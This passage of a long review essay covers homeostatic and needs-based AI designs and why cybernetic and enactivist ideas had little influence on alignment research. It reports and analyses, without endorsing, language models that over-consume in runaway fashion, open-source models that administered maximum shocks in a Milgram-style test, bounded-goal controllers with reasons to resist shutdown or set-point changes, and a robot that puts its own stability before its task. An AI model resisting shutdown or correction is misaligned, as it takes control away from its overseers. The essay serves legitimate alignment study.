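The hand-written rules show that the tasks are easy for an agent that knows what to do. Some trained agents gathered food almost perfectly, but none did appreciably better than random movement once too much food was as bad as too little. Keeping the layout the same in training and testing helped only a little, with the best version scoring −72.91 on the food-only task. A designer can therefore write down a sensible bounded goal and still get an agent that hasn't learned it, at least with these algorithms and this amount of training.

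In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models only numbers, with no map. They tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku in ten runs of 100 steps per model. Each model saw the level of an internal variable and chose how much to consume. The level also rose and fell at random. With a single variable, both models mostly kept the level close to the target.

With two variables, both models sometimes consumed far too much of one resource. The task was not hard, since supplies were unlimited and the variables independent, so a model only had to make up any shortfall and otherwise wait. In one run, GPT-4o mini handled both variables well for about 40 steps, then let one rise, and it finished 227 above its target of 100. In another, it was consuming 325 units at a time by step 99, and the level was 10,984 above target.

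In a different task, the models could harvest ten units per step and divide them between two goods. The more of a good they had already collected, the less reward they earned for adding to it. Both models often put all ten units into one good. A hint about balancing helped but didn't prevent every failure. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add in a forum post about the same tests, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, that a model usually did not recover once it had gone wrong.

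Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent actions, much as Arike and colleagues suspected their drifting investment agents were. They also suggest that training on simple sums of rewards encourages models to neglect one goal for another, and that training with set points or diminishing returns might correct this, though they haven't yet tested it. They give no overall failure rates, and both models date from 2024, so the runs show that such failures happen but not how common they are in current models.

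Another approach leaves the model unchanged and puts a regulator around it. In *The Pro-Action Operator*, Gerpe connects a language model to six linked thermostat-like subsystems, which report their state to the model in words without telling it what to do. Gerpe tested this on 920 cases of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Models with the regulator cooperated more or less depending on their opponent. This suggests that such a regulator can work, but it does not yet show that the regulator makes a model safer.

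Much of the work on bounded goals now comes from Three Laws, a research collective that applies ideas from biology and economics to alignment. Besides the language-model tests, it has published a research agenda for training AI with set points and diminishing returns (December 2025). In July 2026 it published an experiment based on Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which open-source language models administered the maximum electric shocks. The experiment is more about obedience than needs, but it is relevant to whether a model stops when it should.

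### Machines with something to lose

In "Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines" (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed machines that have to maintain themselves, as organisms do. This is more demanding than giving a machine a bounded goal, which can concern anything, including a cupboard.

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, build on that paper. They call a body vulnerable if its condition affects the agent's ability to look after it. For example, a robot that slows down as its battery runs low is least able to reach the charger when it most needs to. They also hold that an agent's set points are not arbitrary, because its viability depends on them.

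In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) studied whether a machine with needs would care about anyone else. They started from experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. In their simplest simulation, one agent has food and its partner has none. Each has either high or low energy. At every step, an agent with high energy that gets no food has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low. The agent with the food can eat it or pass it to its partner, and whoever gets the food has high energy afterwards.

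The agent tries to reduce a number called its drive, which is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. When the agent has high energy and its partner has low energy, eating keeps the agent's drive at 0.05, while passing the food risks dropping it to low energy and so raises its expected drive to 0.35. An agent with only its own needs will therefore eat every time.

Yoshida and Man then coupled the agent's drive to its partner's:

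$$D = D_{\text{self}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

Eating now gives a drive of 1.55, because the partner's hunger counts too, while passing gives an expected drive of 0.37, so the agent passes the food. If both are hungry, it eats first.

The trained agents behaved as this calculation suggests. Across 20 training runs per condition, agents with only their own needs rarely shared food, whether or not they could see their partner's energy level. Coupled agents shared food, which sustained both agents. Those that could also see their partner's level shared mainly when the partner needed food. The 2024 paper reports the same pattern in two harder settings, one where the agent had to carry the food to its partner and one where both agents roamed a field.

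In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) repeated the experiment with a much simpler controller whose every step people can inspect. The agent began with an energy level of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. Without coupling, the agent ate the food and they ended at 0.79 and 0.19. With strong coupling, it gave the food away and they ended at 0.54 and 0.44, so helping left the agent with less energy than eating did. In a longer task, the agent fetched food and carried it past a hazard to its partner. It stopped helping when Sanyal cut the coupling or gave it a false reading of the partner's energy.

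These experiments are evidence against the idea that a machine will care about harm to others because it can be harmed itself. The agents were selfish when they had only their own needs. They helped because of the term for the partner, which designers could include without giving the machine any needs of its own. Sanyal points out that the partner's distress changes the agent's own internal state instead of adding a separate reward for kindness. The two programs do work differently, but in both a person decides how much the partner counts.

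Having needs could still help a machine to understand people's needs. In a further experiment, the agent could see only an outward expression of its partner's energy, comparable to a face. It learned how its own expressions corresponded to its own energy, then used what it had learned to infer its partner's energy. However, Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same link between energy and expression. A robot that used this method on people could misread them badly, since experience with its own overheating motors may help it very little in interpreting a flushed face.

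### Sharing what matters

In *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Cannon asks how things that are relevant to people could become relevant to a machine. Cannon thinks that most alignment researchers start in the wrong place by trying to specify an objective correctly or, like Russell, to give the machine a way of discovering it. A system told to solve climate change might get rid of humanity because the instruction doesn't rule that out, though people would know without being told that this is the wrong kind of solution.

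Cannon's argument draws on the enactivist idea that organisms make sense of the world in light of their own needs:

1. What a being values depends on what is relevant to it.
2. What is relevant to it depends on what kind of being it is.
3. Beings of a similar kind will therefore share values.
4. So to align AI with people, designers should make it as similar in kind to people as possible.

The machine would have a body in a particular place, live among people and their institutions, use tools that extend what it can do, and have to maintain its own precarious existence. Cannon calls this "high bandwidth" alignment, compared with the "low bandwidth" alignment of a machine that merely reasons as people do.

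Step 3 is the weak point. Two hungry people with one loaf of bread might fight over it because they agree about what is relevant. Cannon accepts that similarity guarantees nothing, and notes that people have built nuclear weapons that threaten their own existence. He claims that people and machines would at least understand a problem in the same way, even if they disagreed about how to solve it.

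It is also unclear how human-like a machine's life would have to be for it to recognize what matters to people. A language-model agent that books a trip for parents with a baby may avoid an overnight wait in an airport lounge without ever having been tired, because it has learned from people's writing that such things matter. Cannon could answer that the agent will miss whatever people never write down. That is plausible, but it makes a human-like life one of several possible ways to learn what matters, not a requirement.

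Cannon admits that the approach may have a drawback. People want AI partly because it differs from them, for instance in working without getting tired, and a machine is likely to lose more of this advantage the more closely it resembles a person. A kitchen robot that needs sleep, company and a purpose in life might understand the family very well, but it would be more like another family member than an appliance.

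Cannon recommends that designers make machines similar to people. Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and predicts that any machine with intelligence as general as ours will need a body, and will therefore share the foundations of our morality. He names three of these foundations: resources are finite, individuals need to cooperate to flourish, and everyone depends on a common stock of tools, knowledge and culture. Cruz expects the values of such machines to vary no more than people's do.

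Cruz replies to Bostrom's argument that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. He grants that this is logically possible, but thinks that living in our world will rule out most of the combinations. He gives the example of dogs, which reason less well than dolphins or parrots in some respects but seem intelligent to us because they fit so well into human life.

But Cruz's three conditions explain only why beings must take account of one another, which does not give them a reason to treat one another well. He lists deception and open conflict among the ways of settling a dispute over resources. The second condition also may not hold for the machines that worry people most. A system that can copy itself might cooperate mainly with its copies, and would have less reason to accept humans' terms if it could get what it wanted without them.

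Cruz, who sets special-purpose machines aside, adds that an intelligence too unlike ours will not seem like intelligence to us. Even if that is right, such a system could still be harmful. Agents without bodies already do long, complicated work on computers, and people have to align them whether or not they count as fully intelligent.

### Needs that conflict with ours

A machine with needs has interests, and these may conflict with people's interests or with a decision to switch it off. This objection applies more to some of the three proposals than to others.

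Whether a machine with a bounded goal has a reason to resist shutdown depends largely on how its designers score the time afterward. Suppose a heating controller loses points each hour equal to the square of the room's distance from 20 °C. If it stays on, the room is expected to be 1 degree off for the next 100 hours, for a total of −100. If scoring ends at shutdown, switching the controller off gives a total of 0, which is the better score. If scoring continues while the room sits at 15 °C for those 100 hours, shutdown gives −2,500, and resisting it would improve the score. In both cases, the controller has no need to survive as such, and replacing it with one that kept the room just as warm would give a score at least as high.

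Like the booking agent that faced retraining, the controller would have a reason to resist a new set point, because at 25 °C it would lose 25 points an hour by its present standard. Pihlakas expects that teaching agents to avoid harm will make them easier to interrupt. As of November 2025, Pihlakas had planned but not run tests of whether agents tolerate changes to their objectives.

The objection is most serious for vulnerable machines, because they also protect their own condition. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) proposes tests in which an agent has to keep its energy and temperature stable by resting or seeking food, even when this conflicts with its task. An agent that did well on these tests would sometimes put its own stability before the task people had given it. For example, a kitchen robot might refuse to carry a pan from a burning stove to avoid overheating.

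Proponents reply that a machine with no internal states to protect may be worse. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* suggests that modelling such states could make AI systems less harmfully indifferent to others and more cooperative. Coupling is the most concrete version of this reply, but in Yoshida and Man's formula the agent's own needs count twice as much as its partner's. Sanyal also found that coupling, at any strength tested, produced no help when living costs were medium or high and resources were therefore tight, which is when conflicts of interest are most likely.

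A coupled agent may also reduce its distress in ways its partner wouldn't welcome. It could tamper with the signal, or stop its partner from doing anything painful, such as training for a marathon.

*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) goes further and proposes replacing the reward function with artificial "ecologies" of self-producing units, in which designers set the environmental conditions and selection shapes the units. Because nobody writes an objective, the units can't exploit flaws in one. The paper acknowledges that designers could no longer specify behaviour directly, but presents this as a worthwhile trade. It also argues that worries about hidden goals don't apply to the units in their first evolutionary stages. Later stages are more difficult, because units that resisted removal would presumably leave more successors than units that didn't.

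Cannon and Cruz answer differently, since neither promises a machine without conflicting interests. Cruz expects conflicts like those between people and between cultures, which people often manage to negotiate. But people negotiate partly because they are roughly equal in power. Cannon's trade-off makes his reply stronger, because a machine that had given up its advantages over us would be less dangerous in a dispute, though also less useful.

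The biologist Michael Levin doubts that designers can choose a machine's motives. In *Short thoughts on AI alignment*, he argues that even simple systems show goals and abilities that nobody gave them. One of his examples is Anthrobots, small moving structures grown from human cells. The first major new ability his laboratory found in them was healing, but he warns that later surprises may be less pleasant. He also suspects that a language model's words may reveal little about whatever mind it has.

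Levin explains these motives by proposing that minds enter physical systems instead of arising from their construction, an idea he acknowledges is highly controversial. Even if he is wrong, training can produce goals that no designer chose, and a designer who adds hunger or a fear of damage can't be sure that no other motives will come with it.

Like Koering, Levin points out that people disagree about values, and he wants alignment researchers to be open about which ones they choose. Under Cannon's proposal, researchers would therefore have to decide which human way of life the machine should share.

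Levin compares people's relationship with AI to raising children, who need guidance but also have tendencies of their own that parents should sometimes leave room for. The comparison depends on the machine having interests that deserve respect. Sanyal explicitly declines to claim that the food-sharing agents have such interests. But if designers built a machine whose needs mattered to it, they would have to ask whether switching it off would wrong it, as well as whether it would try to stop them.

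## Why these traditions had little influence on alignment research

Proposals like Cannon's, to have machines share a human way of life, are unusual in alignment research. Most people in the field work on rewards, supervising AI systems or what happens inside neural networks, and few use the vocabulary of von Foerster, Maturana or Varela. The reasons for this are harder to establish.

### Counting names

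Nobody seems to have published a study tracing cybernetic or enactivist ideas through the alignment literature. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) analysed the field's publications for trends and research gaps, and found that activity had grown significantly since 2015, but it did not examine where the field's ideas came from.

Reference lists are rough evidence of how little influence these traditions had. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, sets out five practical problems for machine-learning researchers. It cites 170 works, none by Wiener, Ashby, von Foerster, Maturana or Varela. Omohundro's 2008 argument about AI drives started from economists' theory of rational behaviour, and Bostrom discussed his thesis about intelligence and goals in relation to Hume. Russell's *Human Compatible* is an exception in that it quotes Wiener's 1960 warning.

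Counting cited names can miss influence. *Concrete Problems* doesn't cite von Neumann, Morgenstern or Savage either, although the field plainly owes a great deal to decision theory. It does cite several works on control engineering, and Umpleby says that Wiener's side of cybernetics became part of electrical engineering. It also cites an introduction to empowerment, from a book on self-organisation, and an experiment in which researchers tried to produce an oscillator by artificial evolution but got a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. Some work close to artificial life therefore reached alignment researchers as a warning about objectives.

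The count is weak evidence about Wiener and Ashby, whose ideas could have reached alignment research under other names. It is better evidence about von Foerster, Maturana and Varela, because control engineers generally had no need for the concepts of the observer or self-production.

### Rediscovery

In "The Ground of Optimization" (2020), the alignment researcher Alex Flint defined an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. This definition would also fit Ashby's homeostat, whose magnets returned to the centre after a push. Flint and Ashby both treated a machine and its surroundings as one system. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also meets the definition, a result that had troubled philosophers for decades but that Flint accepted.

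Flint then asked whether a very small change could give a system a different target. Turning the dial does this to a thermostat, but a ball that settles at the bottom of a valley would need a new valley. This matters for goal stability because a machine's target is easy to change if it is a line of text, whether the change corrects it or corrupts it.

Flint presented the definition as an alternative to those of other alignment researchers, not as a development of Ashby's. Flint and Ashby both used the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes how a system's state changes over time, and the resemblance may simply come from that.

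Something similar happened with Pask's idea that people and machines can settle a goal in conversation. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) start from the problem that users often understand their objective only implicitly. They propose that the machine learn a reward function by interacting with the user, and then optimise it. But like Russell, and unlike Pask, they treat the user's intentions as something that already exists for the machine to discover.

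### Open borrowing

Some researchers do borrow openly, mostly from Ashby and Friston. By 2026 several were using Ashby's law of requisite variety, which limits what a regulator can achieve with few responses. Variety is the logarithm of the number of states that one can tell apart. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which proposes cybernetics as the missing science of AI agents, gives the law as

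$$V(E') \ge V(E) - V(R)$$

Here $V(E)$ is the variety of the environment, $V(R)$ is that of the regulator, and $V(E')$ is the variety that remains in the outcome. Suppose a supervisor has four commands for an agent that can go wrong in 32 ways. The failures have 5 bits of variety and the commands have 2, so at least 3 bits remain. Even if the supervisor always picks the best command, there will be at least eight different outcomes.

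The law assumes that different failures lead to different outcomes when the supervisor gives the same command. An off switch breaks this assumption because it turns all 32 failures into the same outcome, a stopped agent. An off switch is therefore unusually valuable to a supervisor with few commands, as long as the agent lets people use it.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses the law to define when people are in control of an AI system. It distinguishes intrinsic variety, which is everything a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do given what it can sense and decide. A supervisor who has an off switch but notices failures too late has high intrinsic variety but low effective variety. The law applies to effective variety, so more controls won't help that supervisor.

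*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* also tries to formalise second-order cybernetics. Its second-order regulator uses an ordinary regulator's performance history to choose a new rule for that regulator. This is close to the slow loop in Ashby's homeostat, but it leaves out von Foerster's main question. A performance history records successes and failures by some standard, and the formula does not include the person who chose that standard.

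*Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis on how to evaluate generative AI, compares training on human feedback to first-order cybernetics, because people judge the outputs and push the model towards a desired state. It then argues that people and AI systems keep changing one another, so nobody can align a model from outside. For example, if people get used to a model's long answers, they may start to rate short ones as careless, and the next model will learn from those ratings.

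The researchers who borrow from Friston are interested in active inference, the free energy principle's account of action, in which an agent acts to make what it senses match what it predicts. In "Predictive Minds" (2023), Jan Kulveit and two co-authors argued that language models largely fit this description but lacked a tight loop between acting on the world and perceiving the results. They expected developers to close the loop, and warned that a model might then reduce its prediction errors by changing the world. Since then, agents that read the results of their own searches and commands have partly closed the loop.

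Andrew Critch's series of posts on boundaries (2022) comes closer to autopoiesis. Critch argued that utility theory lacks the concept of a boundary, which he described as a generalised membrane between a living system and its environment. He defined boundaries mathematically with a version of Friston's Markov blanket. Such a boundary marks where one agent ends and another begins, which makes it possible to identify when one is interfering with the other. The enactivists' objection to Friston's blankets applies here too, because the system need not make its own boundary.

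### A name, a laboratory and a funding rule

Some of the distance between alignment research and cybernetics dates to a dispute within AI. The computer scientist John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" for the proposal that led to the 1956 Dartmouth meeting. Emerson, in *Other Cybernetics for Other AIs*, recounts that the name set McCarthy's group apart from the cyberneticians and kept Norbert Wiener out. More than thirty years later, McCarthy explained that he thought the cyberneticians had concentrated too much on analogue feedback, and that he hadn't wanted to have to treat Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

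The break between cybernetics and AI was not complete. In the year of the Dartmouth meeting, McCarthy and Claude Shannon published *Automata Studies*, a collection that included a chapter by Ashby. McCarthy credited the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider with securing early US Defense Department money for AI research, and Dubberly and Pangaro list Licklider among the participants in the Macy conferences.

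The standard AI textbook, by Russell and Peter Norvig, gives a less personal explanation. Control theorists used calculus and matrices, which suit problems with a fixed set of continuous variables. The founders of AI wanted to work on language and planning, where logic and computation were more useful. The same passage describes Ashby's homeostatic devices, so Russell at least knew of Ashby when he turned to decision theory for a way to align machines.

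The history of von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory is better evidence for an institutional explanation. Müller's *A Brief History of the BCL* (2000) lists 25 grants to the laboratory, 17 of them from the Air Force, the Navy or the Army. From 1969, the Mansfield Amendment restricted military research funding to projects with a direct military purpose. According to Umpleby's *Revisiting Warren S. McCulloch*, von Foerster said that the laboratory's work on cognition had no such purpose.

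Funding continued until September 1972 under one Air Force grant. Müller's list shows no grant for the next eleven months, until a San Francisco foundation paid for a project on the cybernetics of cybernetics. Von Foerster asked to retire in 1974, and the laboratory had closed completely by 1976.

Von Foerster had tried to replace the military funding by proposing a practical project, a database that people could question in everyday language from terminals near their homes. The anonymous reviewers disagreed about what was wrong with it. One thought the machines could not handle the range of human perception, another wanted a different programming language, and a third doubted that research on cognition would be useful to society. A reviewer who knew the AI work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology dismissed the proposal as "incredible".

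*Department of Defense R&D in the University* reports that the amendment made little difference to military-funded work at Stanford, where McCarthy had his AI laboratory, because most of the contracts active in February 1971 already met the new test. Von Foerster's laboratory, by contrast, was vulnerable because it depended on military money for work without a military use.

Second-order cyberneticians also narrowed their own audience. According to Umpleby's history of American cybernetics, members of the American Society for Cybernetics decided at a 1987 meeting in St. Gallen to concentrate almost exclusively on second-order cybernetics. Membership then fell to about a hundred. Meanwhile, von Foerster had found new readers among family therapists, management consultants and sociologists. A theory that includes the observer is useful to a family therapist, who becomes part of the conversation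 by talking to a quarrelling family.

Umpleby also blames American scientists' lack of training in philosophy. That explanation doesn't fit alignment research well, since Bostrom is a philosopher and the field's early writers often discussed philosophy. Umpleby's other suggestion, that many scientists thought objectivity required leaving the observer out, is more plausible.

Fields can also lose touch without a quarrel, a funding crisis or a shortage of results. Mirowski (2003), in *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years*, quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon on operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organisations. In the decade after 1955, people used its methods alongside AI to solve management problems. After about 1960 the fields separated, and new generations in each knew little of the other's methods. This happened even though operations researchers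 had plenty of theorems and practical successes.

### Decision theory and online forums

AI researchers had already adopted an economic picture of agents before alignment became a field. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* describes two decades of work on agents in which researchers judged intelligence by a criterion related to statistical and economic ideas of rationality. It also mentions control theory and neuroscience among the fields that had exchanged ideas with AI, so economics was not the only influence.

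Expected utility suited the early alignment theorists because they were writing about machines nobody had built. Omohundro could draw conclusions about any agent with consistent preferences, whatever it was made of. Ashby's explanation of the homeostat, by contrast, depended on how the machine changed its settings, and an enactivist would have wanted to know how the imagined machine maintained itself.

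Alignment theorists treated goal stability as a problem in logic. A map of safety research from the Future of Life Institute places it close to the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and plans to build a successor that works the same way. To trust the successor, it must accept that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same rules of proof, the agent must also trust its own proofs in general, but Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system of this kind cannot prove that its own proofs are trustworthy. The map also includes adaptive control theory, but lists it under the verification of machines.

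The field's social origins may also help explain why these traditions had little influence. In "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe a community that grew out of effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. They argue that its members recruit people and produce knowledge through the same activities, including web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. Someone who joined through these channels would learn about expected value early but might never come across Maturana's work. This is an inference from their account, because Ahmed and colleagues did not test why particular ideas failed to enter the field.

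Outside ideas did reach the forums. Wentworth repaired a cybernetic theorem on one of them, and Flint and Critch published there too. Decision theory and cybernetics were also connected, since von Neumann worked on both. The forums better explain which ideas newcomers learned first than why most cybernetic ideas remained marginal after people raised them.

### Few results to build on

The statistician Cosma Shalizi gave a harsher explanation in notes on cybernetics that he drafted in the 1990s and last revised around 2002. He wrote that people had done a lot of good science under the name of cybernetics, but that it was not a coherent subject. In his view, the general study of machines turns into dynamics or the theory of computation. The study of communication and control has the problem that animals, machines and societies do these things by quite different mechanisms. What they have in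 common, such as the need for a channel of information, is very general, and Shalizi thought specialists already knew it. He described one remnant of cybernetics as an especially "navel-gazing" sect of systems theory.

In August 2021 Shalizi called his earlier criticism of cybernetics "a little harsh". He now thought he had been too optimistic in believing that people had absorbed ideas such as the need for an effective feedback channel wherever they were useful. But he did not say that cybernetics held together after all, or take back the remark about navel-gazing.

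Shalizi's original criticism also shows why cybernetics could seem to have produced few results even if it had produced many. He mentions a book on how nerve cells encode information that people would once have hailed as a masterpiece of biological cybernetics, but that now counts simply as good neuroscience. Dubberly and Pangaro agree that people in other fields absorbed the ideas and largely forgot where they came from. An alignment researcher who uses information theory may therefore owe something to the cyberneticians without citing them.

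This defence doesn't help second-order cybernetics much, since von Foerster's theory of the observer produced few theorems or experiments that a machine-learning researcher could use. *Concrete Problems* favoured approaches that researchers could easily test by experiment. Enactivists and their allies in artificial life produced more, including Di Paolo's robots and Beer's calculations for the glider, but the systems they studied were very small.

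A shortage of results can't be the whole explanation, however. The early arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom shaped the field even though they also had no benchmarks and little engineering behind them. But they did predict that most capable machines would have reasons to resist being switched off, and other researchers could formalise that prediction and look for exceptions.

The reasons that the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes gave in "Why I'm Not Into the Free Energy Principle" (2023) also concern usefulness. Byrnes studies how brains produce motivation, and had plainly read the literature. He made these objections, among others:

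1. The principle is a tautology that no observation could refute. A tautology can still be useful, but Byrnes did not find that this one gave him insights he couldn't get more easily elsewhere.
2. It applies to bacteria as well as to people, so it is a poor place to start if one wants to know what is special about human brains.
3. It is easier to understand a feedback controller as a feedback controller, and a reinforcement learner as a reinforcement learner, than to translate either into active inference.
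4. People can want something without expecting it, and expect something without wanting it.

The last objection matters especially for machine goals. The booking agent may forecast a fare of 650 euros while aiming for 600. If its owner raises the limit to 700, the agent's goal should change but its forecast should not. Active inference can handle this case by representing preferences separately from ordinary beliefs, but decision theorists already had that separation in the form of $U$ and $P$.

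Byrnes's own account of the brain includes innate drives that steer what the rest of the brain learns, so he was not objecting to feedback or to biology. His criticism is therefore evidence that at least some alignment researchers knew of a theory of self-maintenance and found that it didn't help them.

### A clash of premises

People who deny that machines can have goals might seem to have little reason to study machines with dangerous goals. Maturana and Varela denied that even living things have purposes, and many later enactivists deny that present-day machines do. A researcher who starts by assuming that an AI system has a goal may likewise find little use for a theory that questions the assumption.

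Enactivist premises do not rule out cooperation with alignment researchers, though, since Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are agents but also warn about the risks. An enactivist could reasonably research how an agent without purposes could resist shutdown.

Second-order cybernetics poses a corresponding difficulty because it locates a machine's goal in an observer's description. Whether the machine keeps its goal then seems to depend partly on whether people keep describing it the same way, while an engineer wants to know what the machine will do. Yet alignment researchers have found a use for observer-dependent goals. "Agents and Devices" (2018), by Laurent Orseau and two co-authors, including DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, turned Dennett's idea of stances into a calculation.

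Orseau and colleagues described a system either as a device, by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, or as an agent, by a function that it optimises. They then used Bayes' rule to work out from the system's behaviour which description was more probable. The answer still depends on the observer, who has to choose the possible rules and goals and say how likely each is at the start, but two observers who make the same choices will get the same answer. The difference in premises probably discouraged some readers, but Orseau and colleagues worked with observer-dependent goals once they had a way to calculate with them.

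### Machines without bodies

The success of AI systems without bodies or self-maintenance came too late to explain the original neglect. When Omohundro published in 2008, language models could not yet carry out tasks such as booking a flight, and many roboticists had spent the previous decade and a half arguing that intelligence needs a body. The success better explains why so few researchers turned to enactivism afterwards. *Concrete Problems* cites the program that learned Atari games from the screen and the one that beat a professional Go player. Since then, language models have come to do long, complicated work on computers without having a metabolism.

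An enactivist can fairly answer that the theory was never meant to explain competence, but this gives alignment researchers, who mostly care about what machines will do, less reason to take it up. Even Rafiee and Sutton, who see reinforcement learning as close to enactivism, describe a method that succeeded without machines having to maintain their own existence.

The success of neural networks partly vindicates cybernetics. According to Umpleby's article on McCulloch, people in the 1950s considered either programming a computer to follow a written procedure or building a large network whose parts would organise themselves by learning. Those who went into AI chose written procedures because nobody knew how to make the network work. Von Foerster's circle held conferences on self-organising systems in the early 1960s, partly to understand such networks. Modern AI systems learn much as those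 researchers hoped machines would, although their developers arrived at these methods mainly by other routes.

### Second-order cybernetics and enactivism compared

The institutional explanation fits second-order cybernetics much better than enactivism. Second-order cybernetics lost its main American laboratory about 25 years before alignment research began to take shape, and had few university programmes to train successors. Enactivism was growing when alignment research began. *The Embodied Mind* was widely read in cognitive science, and in the 2000s Di Paolo worked in one of the main centres for artificial life, at the University of Sussex. Alignment researchers could easily have found enactivists, so isolation explains little of enactivism's lack of influence.

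The success of machines without bodies counts against the more ambitious hopes for embodied AI, but it has no bearing on von Foerster's claim that somebody has to say what a machine is for. If anything, that claim became more relevant once companies started training models on people's judgements.

Alignment research grew out of decision theory and machine learning, which is the best-supported explanation of why it started without second-order cybernetics or enactivism. The most useful way to explain why so little changed later is to compare enactivism with Friston's free energy principle. Both are theories of how living things maintain themselves, and both were available to alignment researchers in the 2010s. Kulveit openly used the free energy principle and Byrnes rejected it in detail, but alignment researchers mostly did neither with enactivism. Friston's fame may explain some of the difference.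 But his theory also came with equations that researchers could apply to a language model, just as Ashby's law of requisite variety came with an inequality and Dennett's intentional stance later acquired a calculation.

This suggests that the form of an idea mattered as much as its premises. Enactivists have not yet offered a way to calculate how precarious or adaptive a machine is, except for systems about as simple as the glider. An alignment researcher who accepted their whole argument would still have to work out what to measure.
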